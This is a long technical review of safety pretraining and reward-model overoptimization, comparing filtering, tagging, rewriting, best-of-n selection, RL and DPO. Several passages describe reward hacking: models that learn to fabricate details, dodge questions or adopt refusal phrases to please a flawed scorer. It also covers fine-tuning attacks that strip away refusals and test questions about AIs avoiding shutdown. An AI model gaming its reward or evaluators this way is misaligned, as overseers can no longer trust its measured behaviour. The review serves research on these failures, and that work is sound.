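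The raters did find that Perspective became less informative as the models improved. After strong measures against toxicity, most of the outputs it rated as probably toxic were false alarms. This can happen without exploitation. Suppose a scorer flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's outputs are toxic, about 9% of the flagged texts are false alarms. If only 0.5% are toxic, the share is 69%. Conditional training may have reached this point in the 2023 study. Its average toxicity score of 0.0011 was only about twice the cutoff for the "good" label, 0.00056. At that level, small differences in score between methods may be weak evidence of how toxic their outputs are.

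### No method learned from its own outputs

Even with a gold score, the study would not have included on-policy training, the subject of Dearnaley's main warning. Both reward-weighted methods normally learn from a model's own outputs too. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) alternates between collecting fresh attempts from the current model and training on them with weights, so a behavior that scores well becomes more common in the next round's data. The pretraining version used the weights without collecting fresh attempts, so an overrated sentence got a little extra weight each time it occurred in the dataset but never became more common.

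The method can also work on fixed data, and Peng and colleagues reported good results with it on simulated control tasks. So the missing loop doesn't explain why the reward-weighted language models did badly, but it does mean their failure isn't evidence of what happens when a scorer judges a model's own writing.

The team tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty in the fine-tuning stage but, according to a footnote, left it out because the results weren't competitive with supervised fine-tuning. The paper gives no numbers and doesn't explain what went wrong. If those models failed to reach low misalignment scores, that would be a failure to optimize the proxy, which is the opposite of overoptimization.

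In the forum post, the team argued that conditional training is likely to exploit reward models less than reinforcement learning does, because it doesn't maximize reward, resembles quantilization and gives the model no influence over its own training data. The post fairly describes these more speculative conclusions as hypotheses. Conditional training does have those properties, but the team never measured exploitation under either method.

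### What the other checks could catch

The 2023 study measured divergence from GPT-3 on text that GPT-3 wrote, by checking how probable that text was under each model. *MAUVE* (2021), which proposes a way to compare machine text with human text, distinguishes between the error of writing things that people would hardly ever write and the error of being unable to write things that they would. KL divergence captures one or the other, depending on its direction. The version in the 2023 study, with GPT-3 in the place of people, mostly captures the second, so it may do little to reveal whether a model has learned to produce strange, overrated text.

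Suppose a model matches GPT-3 except that 10% of its outputs are one insult that is rated too highly and that GPT-3 writes once in a billion texts. The divergence is only 0.11 nats when measured on GPT-3's text, because the model gives all other text 90% of the probability that GPT-3 does. It is 1.7 nats when measured on the model's own text, and would be higher if GPT-3 wrote the insult more rarely.

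The measure can also miss damage from false alarms. If a biased scorer made a topic 100 times rarer, and that topic had accounted for 1% of GPT-3's text, the divergence would rise by only 0.04 nats. Welbl and colleagues warn that any measure based on the probability of text has this problem, and prove that a filter on a model's outputs can suppress a whole topic while barely changing the average. The measure also penalizes some changes that developers want. A model that never wrote anything toxic would score worse because it couldn't reproduce GPT-3's toxic text, and the paper acknowledges that the measure favors models trained the way GPT-3 was. This may be part of why filtering scored so badly on this measure, since its scores on GLUE and HumanEval were close to those of ordinary pretraining.

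The team found the divergence useful for spotting gross failures, such as endless repetition. They also measured variety through the range of words across 2,048 samples and the share of distinct words within each one. Conditional training and, to a lesser degree, filtering reduced the range of words. Models trained with the other three feedback objectives kept that range but repeated words slightly more within a text. No model collapsed into a few stock outputs, which pure reward maximization would be expected to cause. But these checks measure only variety, so a model could pass them while writing thousands of different insults that the scorer fails to detect.

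### An experiment that would answer the question

A proper test would use the same flawed scorer in every method, without using a gold score in any of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual design, which Gao and colleagues introduced. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies based on language models with 70 million and 160 million parameters. Both papers study reinforcement learning. A proper test would also need to use the same small proxy to filter and label training text.

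All the models should start from the same partly pretrained network, because an untrained one would give the scorer only gibberish to judge. One copy would continue on filtered text, another on labelled text and a third on text weighted by reward. A fourth would train on fresh samples of its own writing, weighted the same way, and a fifth would use reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. All five would start using the signal at the same point in training and train on the same number of scored tokens, so that neither timing nor amount of data could explain differences in their results. The researchers would need to test each method at several settings, from weak to strong, and choose those settings without looking at the gold score.

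They would then compare gold scores between models with equal proxy scores. Matching the models by KL divergence instead would not be fair, as Gao and colleagues' comparison with best-of-n sampling showed. People should also rate some of the outputs, especially those the proxy scores as safe, because any overrated text will be among them. A few hundred ratings wouldn't be enough, since even if raters found no harmful text among 3,000 such outputs, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000.

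Researchers could make the test clearer by planting a flaw in the proxy. They could choose a distinctive insult, have the proxy rate it as perfectly safe, and put it in one of every 10,000 training sentences. A text search could then count how often each model produces it. If the filter and the labels were as strict as in 2023, and both worked sentence by sentence, the insult should appear in at most 0.04% of sentences from the filtered model and 0.2% from the labelled one. If reinforcement learning produced the insult far more often at the same proxy score, that would be strong evidence for Dearnaley's distinction. If the insult became equally common under all the methods whenever their proxy scores matched, the choice between labels and rewards would matter much less than how strongly developers optimize the score.

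## How do filtering, labelling, rewriting and rewarding compare in later pretraining work?

Later studies have tried these uses of a safety signal on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, about 55 times the size of those in the 2023 comparison. None of them used the same scorer with every method, so they can't replace the experiment just described. But one has a judge score the model's own writing during pretraining, which nobody did in 2023. Several also use harsher tests, such as asking the models for harmful help or retraining them afterwards.

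### Rewriting text and tagging it

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured their attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. After safety fine-tuning, all the models refused nearly every harmful request, so the team made the test harder by training each model further on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Harmless training like this often undoes a model's tendency to refuse.

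To see which changes to the pretraining data mattered, they added them one at a time.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after the math training |
|---|---|
| All the web text, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 (safe) | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten text that had scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues made from text scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus moral lessons made from those dialogues | 20.0% |

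Filtering alone made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. All of the improvement came from imitation targets, and average scores on nine ability tests barely changed, staying between 42.7% and 43.5%. The improvement wasn't all due to the scorer, though, because Llama 3.1 8B wrote the new text. Its developer had already trained it to refuse harmful requests, so the new models were also copying a safer model.

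The team inserted the warning tag at 5% of the positions in unsafe passages. When they used the tag to drop risky continuations, a method they call SafeBeam, the rate fell to about 8%. When they introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%.

SafeBeam selects very strongly. Sam and colleagues ran it for 256 tokens, and it discarded half of the candidates at each token. Discarding half can at most double how common a flawed text is, but these ceilings multiply, as they do when software filters a text sentence by sentence. A flawed text could therefore become up to 2 to the power of 256 times as common. That ceiling is too high to offer any protection, but SafeBeam also keeps the most probable of the remaining candidates, so strange text still tends to be discarded.

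### A lower start or a sturdier model?

The main results of the safety pretraining paper led to a dispute on the forum where Dearnaley had praised it.

| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety fine-tuning | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After safety fine-tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After further math training | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

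The outer columns of the first and last rows match the paper's text, which gives 44% and 11% before safety fine-tuning and 38.8% and 8.3% after the math training (8.4% in the abstract). The text describes the middle row's rates only as near zero. The remaining figures come from a commenter who quoted the paper's chart. The paper attributes the low rates to safety pretraining in general, but they depend on SafeBeam. With ordinary decoding, the safety-pretrained model still complied with 23% of harmful requests after the math training.

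Maini and colleagues describe the last row as "a stark contrast in robustness". The commenter disagreed, noting that the math training had brought the ordinary model back to 88% of its rate before any safety fine-tuning, the safety-pretrained model to 80%, and the version with SafeBeam to 72%. On this reading, the safety fine-tuning wore off in all three cases, and the safety-pretrained models ended lower mainly because they had started lower. The commenter also pointed out that the paper describes the ordinary model's rate as nearly quadrupling, although it rose from 1.6% to 38.8%, a factor of 24.

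Dearnaley suggested the paper might have meant the rise in percentage points, which was 37.2 for the ordinary model and 8.3 with SafeBeam. He agreed about the lower start but pointed out that safety pretraining was ahead at every stage.

The commenter's percentages aren't quite comparable, because the models completed the beginnings of harmful texts in the test before safety fine-tuning but responded to four standard sets of harmful requests in the later tests. Even so, the commenter's reading fits the numbers better than the paper's. Safety pretraining seems to have had more effect on what the model does once its fine-tuning has worn off than on how long the fine-tuning lasts. That is still useful to anyone who expects customers to retrain the model.

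Dearnaley made a more serious mistake in reading the middle column as ordinary pretraining followed by safety fine-tuning. Both columns he compared are for models with safety pretraining, and the difference between them comes from SafeBeam. They therefore don't support his conclusion that safety pretraining leaves a model less than half as vulnerable as safety fine-tuning does.

### What a filter can and can't remove

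Sam and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Maini's, also found a weakness in pretraining only on safe text. Of the four schedules they compared, it produced the least safe models before fine-tuning, at least with ordinary decoding.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on scorer errors. They invented a small world of drugs and effects in which it is acceptable to say what a drug does, even if the effect is harmful, but not to say which drug will cause a given harm. They generated training text and filtered out every statement of the second kind, which they could do without mistakes because the rule is exact.

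Models with 135 million parameters worked out the forbidden answers anyway. A model that has read that drug B leads to heart failure can learn to name drug B when asked what causes heart failure, because it has seen harmless effects described both from drug to effect and from effect to drug. After safety fine-tuning, the model refused direct requests. But when the researchers supplied the first word of its reply, it gave harmful answers 31% of the time, and after harmless fine-tuning it did so 43% of the time. Rewriting the forbidden statements as warnings raised these rates to 43% and 62%. Removing every mention of a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%.

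Filtering is more likely to work when the aim is to keep a model ignorant of a whole subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for subjects such as biological weapons, which their models were too small to learn. They trained a classifier to identify medical tokens. In one version, those tokens stayed in the language model's input but it was not trained to predict them. In another, a placeholder replaced them.

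The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering worked better on the larger ones. With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was less effective, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. Rathi and Radford used their own labelling method to choose which tokens counted in this test, so exam questions are a more independent check. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance. They did slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology and about as well in other subjects.

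These models were also easier to teach to refuse. After the same refusal training, the model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing many more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford think it only had to detect unfamiliar words. That would explain why Maini and colleagues got the opposite result, because requests for help with harassment or fraud use words that are common in the safe part of the web.

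The filter still depends on a proxy, as Rathi and Radford acknowledge. Their classifier looks for text that contains medical knowledge, but they want to remove text that gives a model medical ability, and some of that text may not look medical. When they flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold so that the filter removed more text made up for a poor classifier if the model was large enough, but it also made the model somewhat worse at everything else it learned.

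### Adding examples of good behavior

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) compared removing bad examples with adding good ones. They suspected that models learn how an AI should behave from what people write about AI, much of which describes machines that lie or seize power. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they used a list of blocked terms to remove the 9% of pretraining documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines as evil. For two others, they added invented stories, articles and papers about AIs facing hard choices, which made up about 1% of the training data.

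Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions used to test the models. In each question, an AI chooses between two actions, and the bad one is always tempting, for example because it lets the AI avoid being shut down. The added documents covered the situations in one set of questions but not those in a second set.

| Pretraining data | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, new situations |
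|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, and the second column shows that the models weren't just recalling the answers. However, guessing would produce a bad choice 50% of the time, so the ordinary model had hardly any preference to correct. The questions also ask only what an AI would do, so they don't measure how a model behaves when it has a real task and no list of options.

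Most of the difference survived further training. After the same fine-tuning, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%. The good examples lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. They also worked when the team added them only in the last 1% of training. After fine-tuning, even the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs chose better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior makes it easier to correct later, which is similar to Maini's explanation for why safe-only text failed.

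The safety signal in this study was the developers' own choice of the right action in each situation, and the model learned to predict that action. No scorer rated the documents. If the developers had chosen wrongly, the model would have learned to predict the wrong action, but only as often as the documents described it.

### Teaching a model to check its own text

As a different remedy for the problem they had found, Li and colleagues split each document into stretches of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier called Qwen3Guard to rate each one. They inserted the resulting label, "safe" or "unsafe", directly after the stretch. This teaches the model to judge what it has just written, whereas Korbak and colleagues' labels came before the text and taught the model to write text that matches a given label. Li and colleagues always followed an "unsafe" label with a marker that ends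 the text, so the model also learned to stop there. During fine-tuning, each reply began with a label for the user's request, which lets the model refuse before it has written anything harmful.

In the invented world of drugs, this method used the same text as the first filter. The rate of harmful answers fell from 31% to 8% when the team supplied the first word, and from 43% to 2% after harmless fine-tuning. Accuracy on legitimate questions was 75%.

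The team then pretrained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of real web text, and attacked it by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Afterwards it complied with 7% of the test requests, compared with more than 75% for an ordinary model. Maini's released model, SafeLM, also complied with more than 75%, or more than 60% when used with SafeBeam. But SafeLM had different pretraining and fine-tuning data, so the labels alone may not explain the difference between it and the team's model.

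The low figure also depends on a company controlling how others use its model. Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of each model's original fine-tuning examples into the attacker's data. For their own model, they also started every reply with the marker that opens a verdict. Without these measures, the rate after the attack was 79.5% instead of 7%, and harmless fine-tuning alone raised it from 0% to 21%. The method therefore gives little protection to a model that anyone can download and change.

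Putting the verdicts into pretraining as well as fine-tuning raised the share of unsafe responses the model caught from 80% to 91%, though slightly more of its warnings were false alarms.

As with SafeBeam, the model judges its own writing, but stopping a text doesn't make any other text more common, so the method doesn't tend to search for passages that the judge overrates. If Qwen3Guard regularly misses some kind of harm, though, the model will probably learn to judge it safe and keep writing.

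### From imitation to approval

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, is the one study that rewards a model during pretraining. Its method is called self-improving pretraining. The researchers used a Llama model with 1.4 billion parameters, sometimes continuing its training and sometimes starting again from random weights. In the fullest version of the method, each step goes as follows.

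1. The software cuts a document into an opening and the 128 tokens that come next.
2. A second model rewrites those 128 tokens, making them safe if they were unsafe. The opening stays as it was, so the model learns how to continue safely from an unsafe start.
3. The model in training writes its own continuations, up to 16 of them.
4. A judge scores the original, the rewrite and the model's attempts, and the training software updates the model according to the scores.

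The rules stay the same throughout training, but their effect changes. At first the model's own outputs are poor, so the judge usually chooses the original or the rewrite, and the model learns by imitating text it didn't write. This is close to filtering, with the judge choosing between two fixed texts. As the model improves, the judge chooses the model's outputs more often. The model then learns from whichever of its own outputs the judge ranks highest, which is on-policy reward maximization.

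A mistake by the judge can then spread. Suppose the judge always ranks one flawed continuation first, and the model writes it 1% of the time. In 16 attempts, it will appear at least once, and so win, about 15% of the time. The original and the rewrite don't prevent this, because the judge ranks the flawed continuation above them too.

Tan and colleagues compared three ways of updating the model. The simplest is to imitate either the rewrites or the model's own attempts, without a judge. The second is to imitate the candidate the judge scores highest. The third, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the highest-scoring candidate more probable relative to the lowest-scoring one, so it can push the model away from bad text as well as toward good text.

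In the safety experiments, the judge's score combined safety with quality. The table gives the results of continued training. Quality in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which a grader preferred the model's text to the starting model's.

| Training | Quality, ordinary openings | Quality, unsafe openings | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 76.9 |
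| Ordinary pretraining | 54.5 | 52.6 | 75.5 |
| Imitate rewrites | 52.7 | 50.6 | 86.5 |
| Imitate own attempts, no judge | 2.0 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| Imitate the winner, rewrite or own attempt | 49.0 | 51.8 | 85.0 |
| DPO, original and 1 attempt | 55.7 | 84.7 | 82.5 |
| DPO, original and 16 attempts | 73.6 | 77.7 | 91.1 |

Imitating rewrites produced about two thirds of the best method's gain in safety, and the rewards added much more to quality than to safety. The pattern was stronger when training from scratch. Safety scores were 85.2 with ordinary pretraining, 96.7 with imitating rewrites, and 97.5 when the judge chose between a rewrite and the model's own attempt. But letting the judge choose raised quality on ordinary openings from 1.6 to 32.4. Based on these results, a developer who only wants safer text and has a good rewriter has little reason to accept the risks of a reward.

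The model with the highest safety score in the table is useless. It trained on its own attempts with nobody judging them, and it ended up writing meaningless strings of words and symbols, even though no reward pushed it to. Such strings are safe, so a safety score by itself is a poor gold score, because it can't distinguish a careful model from a broken one. Here the problem was immediately obvious from the quality comparisons.

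It is harder to tell whether the rewarded models exploited their judge. In the safety experiments, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B judged the candidates during training, and GPT-OSS-120B graded the results. Although the two models are separate, they worked from the same safety instructions and may miss some of the same problems. Safety scores generally rose as the number of attempts increased from 1 to 16, so overoptimization had not set in by then. But continued training lasted only 2,000 steps. To test for overoptimization properly, the team would have to train for longer and plot both judges' scores along the way, as Gao and colleagues did.

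The quality and factuality experiments used GPT-OSS-120B as both the training judge and the grader. After training for quality, the model's text beat the starting model's 86.3% of the time, but this win rate measures the training objective on new openings. It would be just as high if the model had learned to exploit the judge.

Some of the improvement must be real, since average scores on multiple-choice tests, which need no judge, rose from 47.6 to 50.8. Another comparison suggests that part of it may not be real. With eight attempts per opening, the team trained one model with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and another with the fine-tuned Llama. When GPT-OSS-120B graded them, the first won 84.3% of its comparisons with the starting model and the second won 72.1%, but their multiple-choice scores were only 1.5 points apart. GPT-OSS-120B may simply be the better judge, or the first model may have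 learned to produce the kind of answer GPT-OSS-120B rates highly. A third judge, or a few hundred human comparisons, could have distinguished the two explanations.

Only one of these studies trained a model on scores of that model's own outputs. It is also the only one that sometimes used the same judge for training and for grading the results.

| Study | Use of the signal | Does anything score the model's own outputs? | Was a gold score kept apart? |
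|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues | Filtering, rewriting, refusals, tags | Not in training; with SafeBeam, the model's own tag predictions rank candidates | Yes, a separate judge of harmful replies |
| Sam and colleagues | The same, started at different times | The same | Yes, the same judge |
| Rathi and Radford | Filtering single tokens | No | Yes, medical exams |
| Tice and colleagues | Filtering; added examples of AI behavior | No | Partly: questions on new situations, but only multiple choice |
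| Li and colleagues | Verdicts after each stretch of text | Not in training; the model judges its own text as it writes | Yes, GPT-5.4-mini |
| Tan and colleagues, safety | Rewriting and reward | Yes, in training | Yes, a different model with the same safety instructions |
| Tan and colleagues, quality and factuality | Reward | Yes, in training | Only multiple-choice tests |

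## Is the same scorer exploited more under reinforcement learning?

Experiments on already pretrained models come closer to answering this question than the pretraining studies do. Several of them compared picking a model's best-scoring outputs with using reinforcement learning to train the same model to score higher on the same scorer. When both methods have raised the proxy score by the same amount, reinforcement learning doesn't clearly exploit the scorer more. But it can raise the score much further, and late in training much of that gain doesn't reflect a real improvement in the outputs.

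### One reward model used in two ways

Gao and colleagues compared best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning in 2022, setting the pattern for later studies. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these choices.

They measured how far each method had moved the model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. Shifting a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 by an amount s gives a divergence of s²/2 nats, so doubling the shift doubles d but quadruples the KL divergence. The gold score, counted from its starting value, followed these curves:

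- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. The team fitted both to the data separately for each method. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gold score fell.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The best-of-n curve, fitted to results for up to 1,000 samples, correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite, so it summarizes the data without explaining it.

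KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning seems to exploit the scorer less because it uses more KL divergence. Under best-of-n, KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the model the previous one produced, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. Some of that divergence is unrelated to the score. Suppose an answer has 100 places where the model picks one of two equally good synonyms, and training happens to shift the odds from 50:50 to 90:10. This adds about 37 nats without making any answer better or worse. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a lot while adding little KL divergence.

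The proxy score is a fairer scale, since both methods are meant to raise it. On that scale, they looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a lower gold score than best-of-n at the same proxy score, but later reached a higher peak gold score.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added one, the model stopped moving away from its starting policy sooner, but its gold score at a given KL divergence was no better. Korbak, Perez and Buckley had credited the penalty with making reinforcement learning work for language models. In this experiment, stopping training early would have had the same effect on the gold score, though Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their settings.

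### Where the extra score comes from

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer open models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. They trained small reward models on the preferences of two larger ones, whose average score served as the gold score. They then used the small reward models both to pick the best of up to 256 answers and to provide the reward for 600 steps of reinforcement learning with a light KL penalty. Both procedures started from the same fine-tuned language models.

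The team put all the scores on a common scale, then calculated the share of the proxy score's gain that did not appear in the gold score. For example, if the proxy score rises by 1 and the gold score by 0.6, 40% of the gain is false.

| Language model and reward model | False share, best-of-n at 4 nats | False share, reinforcement learning at 4 nats | False share, reinforcement learning at step 600 |
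|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, scored by Qwen | 24% | 14% | 41% |
| Qwen, scored by Llama | 28% | −14% | 43% |
| Llama, scored by Qwen | 37% | 45% | 61% |
| Llama, scored by Llama | 34% | 17% | 66% |

Four nats is close to the highest KL divergence that picking the best of 256 can reach. At four nats, reinforcement learning had the lower false share in three of the four pairings. (The negative figure means the gold score rose more than the proxy score.) The comparison probably favors reinforcement learning, because it tends to gain less proxy score than best-of-n at the same KL divergence. The figures are also uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Still, nothing here suggests that training exploits a scorer more than selection does from the start.

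By step 600, the models had moved 112 to 261 nats. Best-of-n would need at least 10⁴⁹ samples to move that far. The proxy scores kept climbing, while the gold scores mostly leveled off instead of falling, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. The gold score also did not fall under best-of-n with up to 256 samples.

The models learned different behaviors depending on what their reward model overrated. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, even invented ones. When asked about laws, novels and studies that don't exist, the models trained on it made up details 97% to 100% of the time, up from 83% to 95% before. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. The Llama model trained on it left 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 21%, and its share of correct answers fell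 from 35% to 2%.

One flaw didn't grow during training. Neither reward model penalized or rewarded answers that adopted a user's mistaken suggestion, and after training the models followed such suggestions about as often as before. The mathematics of reward updates predicts this, since a flaw spreads only if replies that contain it score higher than the average reply. A safety scorer that gives insults and polite replies the same score won't stop a model's insults or make them more common.

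Formatting became an exploit only after long training. In the pairing of Qwen with Qwen, headings, lists and similar features accounted for none of the false gain at step 100 but 35% of it at step 600. Picking the best of 256 answers never produced this effect.

Scorer quality also made a large difference. When the team picked the best of 64 answers, on average 42% of the gain was false for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs of answers, and 17% for those trained on 80,000.

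Two scorers can be equally good at selecting answers but perform very differently as rewards. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) built two reward models that judge each step of a math solution, one trained with correctness labels and one without (*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*). When each picked the best of eight solutions, accuracy was 60.0% with the labelled scorer and 60.1% with the unlabelled one. With the labelled scorer as the only reward, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to exploit it in fewer than 50 rounds of training, and a smaller model did so after several hundred. The same two models finished training on the unlabelled scorer with no sign of exploitation, although a third model did exploit it. Choosing among eight answers moves a model by at most 1.2 nats, so it is a poor test of whether a scorer will be exploited as a reward.

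*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that the rise and fall Gao and colleagues saw under best-of-n is common. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models by having each pick the best of up to 405 answers. Of the three, the standard reward model gave its own picks the highest scores, but a gold reward model rated those picks the lowest. Making the choice less strict doesn't necessarily solve this. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that it helped only modestly to draw one of 75 candidate robot movements at random, with better-scoring ones more likely, instead of always taking the top one.

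### When a higher reward means worse answers

Khalaf and colleagues list four ways the true reward may change as selection gets stronger: it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case under training. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward checked only the form of the reply and strongly favored refusals. The researchers trained a fine-tuned model on this reward, then used a far larger model as a judge to compare its answers with those it gave before this training. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the reward rose while the answers got steadily worse, and the judge classed 43% of the final outputs as exploiting the reward. That share was higher among the outputs whose reward had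 gone up, so the faults were not all left over from before this training.

Larger models exploited the reward less often, but 55% of a 32-billion-parameter model's answers were still worse than before training. Adding a check against reference answers reduced exploitation at every size, from 43% to 26% for the smallest model and from 18% to 12% for the largest. Average answer quality now improved.

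The same researchers also kept a reward fixed and changed the training algorithm. The reward was an extreme one, giving +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. With RLOO, 67% to 68% of the outputs exploited it, compared with 48% to 53% with GRPO. With DAPO, the share fell from 67% for the smallest model to 46% for one four times as large. All three algorithms are on-policy, meaning they train the model on its own outputs, so this can't be the only thing that determines how much a model exploits a scorer. Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO weakens extreme rewards by rescaling the scores within each group of answers.

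The experiments didn't include offline training or selection, so they don't show that another use of these rewards would have been safer. A best-of-n selector using the extreme reward would also have picked the refusal phrase whenever it was among the samples.

### Overoptimization when nobody scores new outputs

If exploitation arose only from training a model on its own outputs, training on a fixed dataset should prevent it. Tan and colleagues applied direct preference optimization (DPO) to a model's fresh attempts, but DPO is usually done offline, on a fixed set of labelled pairs. It also has no separate reward model to exploit.

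Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two similar methods, including IPO, on summaries of Reddit posts, using models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. In place of a gold score, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to a human-written one. As the KL divergence from the original model grew, this win rate rose and then fell. When the penalty for diverging was weak, most models did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

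The team found that Gao's curve for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), fitted these win rates well. However, a quadratic in d, the shape Gao found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the fit is weak evidence of a common cause. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) also reports a rise and fall in offline training, with similar curves for several objectives.

The explanation lies in what DPO asks of the model. For each pair, training maximizes

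log σ(β · log[π(better)/p(better)] − β · log[π(worse)/p(worse)]),

where p is the original model's probability for an answer, π is the new model's, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the odds between the two answers matter. Suppose a model gives each of them a probability of 10%, which leaves 80% for all other answers. If training lowers the better answer to 5% and the worse one to 0.05%, the odds go from even to 100 to 1, and the objective improves. But the other answers now have a combined probability of almost 95%, and this pair gives no information about which of them should gain.

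Rafailov and colleagues showed this with a small artificial task that had only one labelled pair in its data. DPO and the two similar methods made both labelled sequences less likely and gave substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data. In the summarization experiments, the win rate at first rose as the preferred summaries became less likely, but past a certain point it fell.

Nobody had rated the answers that gained probability, so part of the offline failure is not exploitation of the safety signal. Another part is closer to exploitation, because models learned simple features of the preferred answers, such as length. Smaller models relied on length much more heavily. Correcting for length changed when the decline happened but didn't prevent it.

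Unlike DPO, filtering and conditional training can't succeed by making good and bad examples both rarer, because they raise the probability of the texts they train on rather than only the odds between two texts. If DPO is typical of offline reinforcement learning, Dearnaley was right to rank it below labelled pretraining. But he expected trouble from errors in the scores, and DPO can go wrong even when every label is correct.

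### Sampling, selection strength or the number of updates?

Reinforcement learning differs from best-of-n and from offline training in several ways at once, and these experiments only partly separate them.

On-policy sampling can help. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) compared on-policy with offline training on four datasets, including one about harmlessness. Both overoptimized, but on-policy training generally did better at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak on all four. The higher peak is more convincing because it doesn't depend on KL divergence being a fair scale. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) proposes that offline methods restrain the model poorly because they apply the restraint only to text the current model didn't generate.

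*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) trained a model to write its output in a strict format. With a weak KL penalty, DPO could let the model drift away from the format, because the labelled pairs didn't cover most of the ways to break it. On-policy training immediately gave a reward of −1 to any output that broke the format.

On-policy sampling can also do harm. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that, with the same detector-assisted labels, on-policy training could produce far more deceptive models than offline training. Whether it did depended on how accurate the detector was and how strongly training penalized movement away from the original model.

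These results most likely differ because scoring fresh outputs corrects the faults a scorer detects but reinforces those it scores too highly. A format checker rarely accepts a broken format, so more checking helps. A safety scorer is much less reliable, especially on text unlike its training data.

Retraining the scorer as the model changes should then reduce the damage. Gao and colleagues calculated from their curve that replacing the reward model at k equal stages would raise the final gold score by βd log k, assuming α and β stay the same and the distances covered in each stage sum to the total distance d. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* later reported that overoptimization shrank over successive rounds but never disappeared, and that the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

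Selection strength explains much of the apparent difference between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found similar gold scores when they compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, and Wang and colleagues found no clear excess of false gains under reinforcement learning at 4 nats. In one of the Wang runs, the false share of the gains rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600, with the same scorer and on-policy sampling throughout. Stopping that run early would have kept most of the real improvement and avoided much of the false gains.

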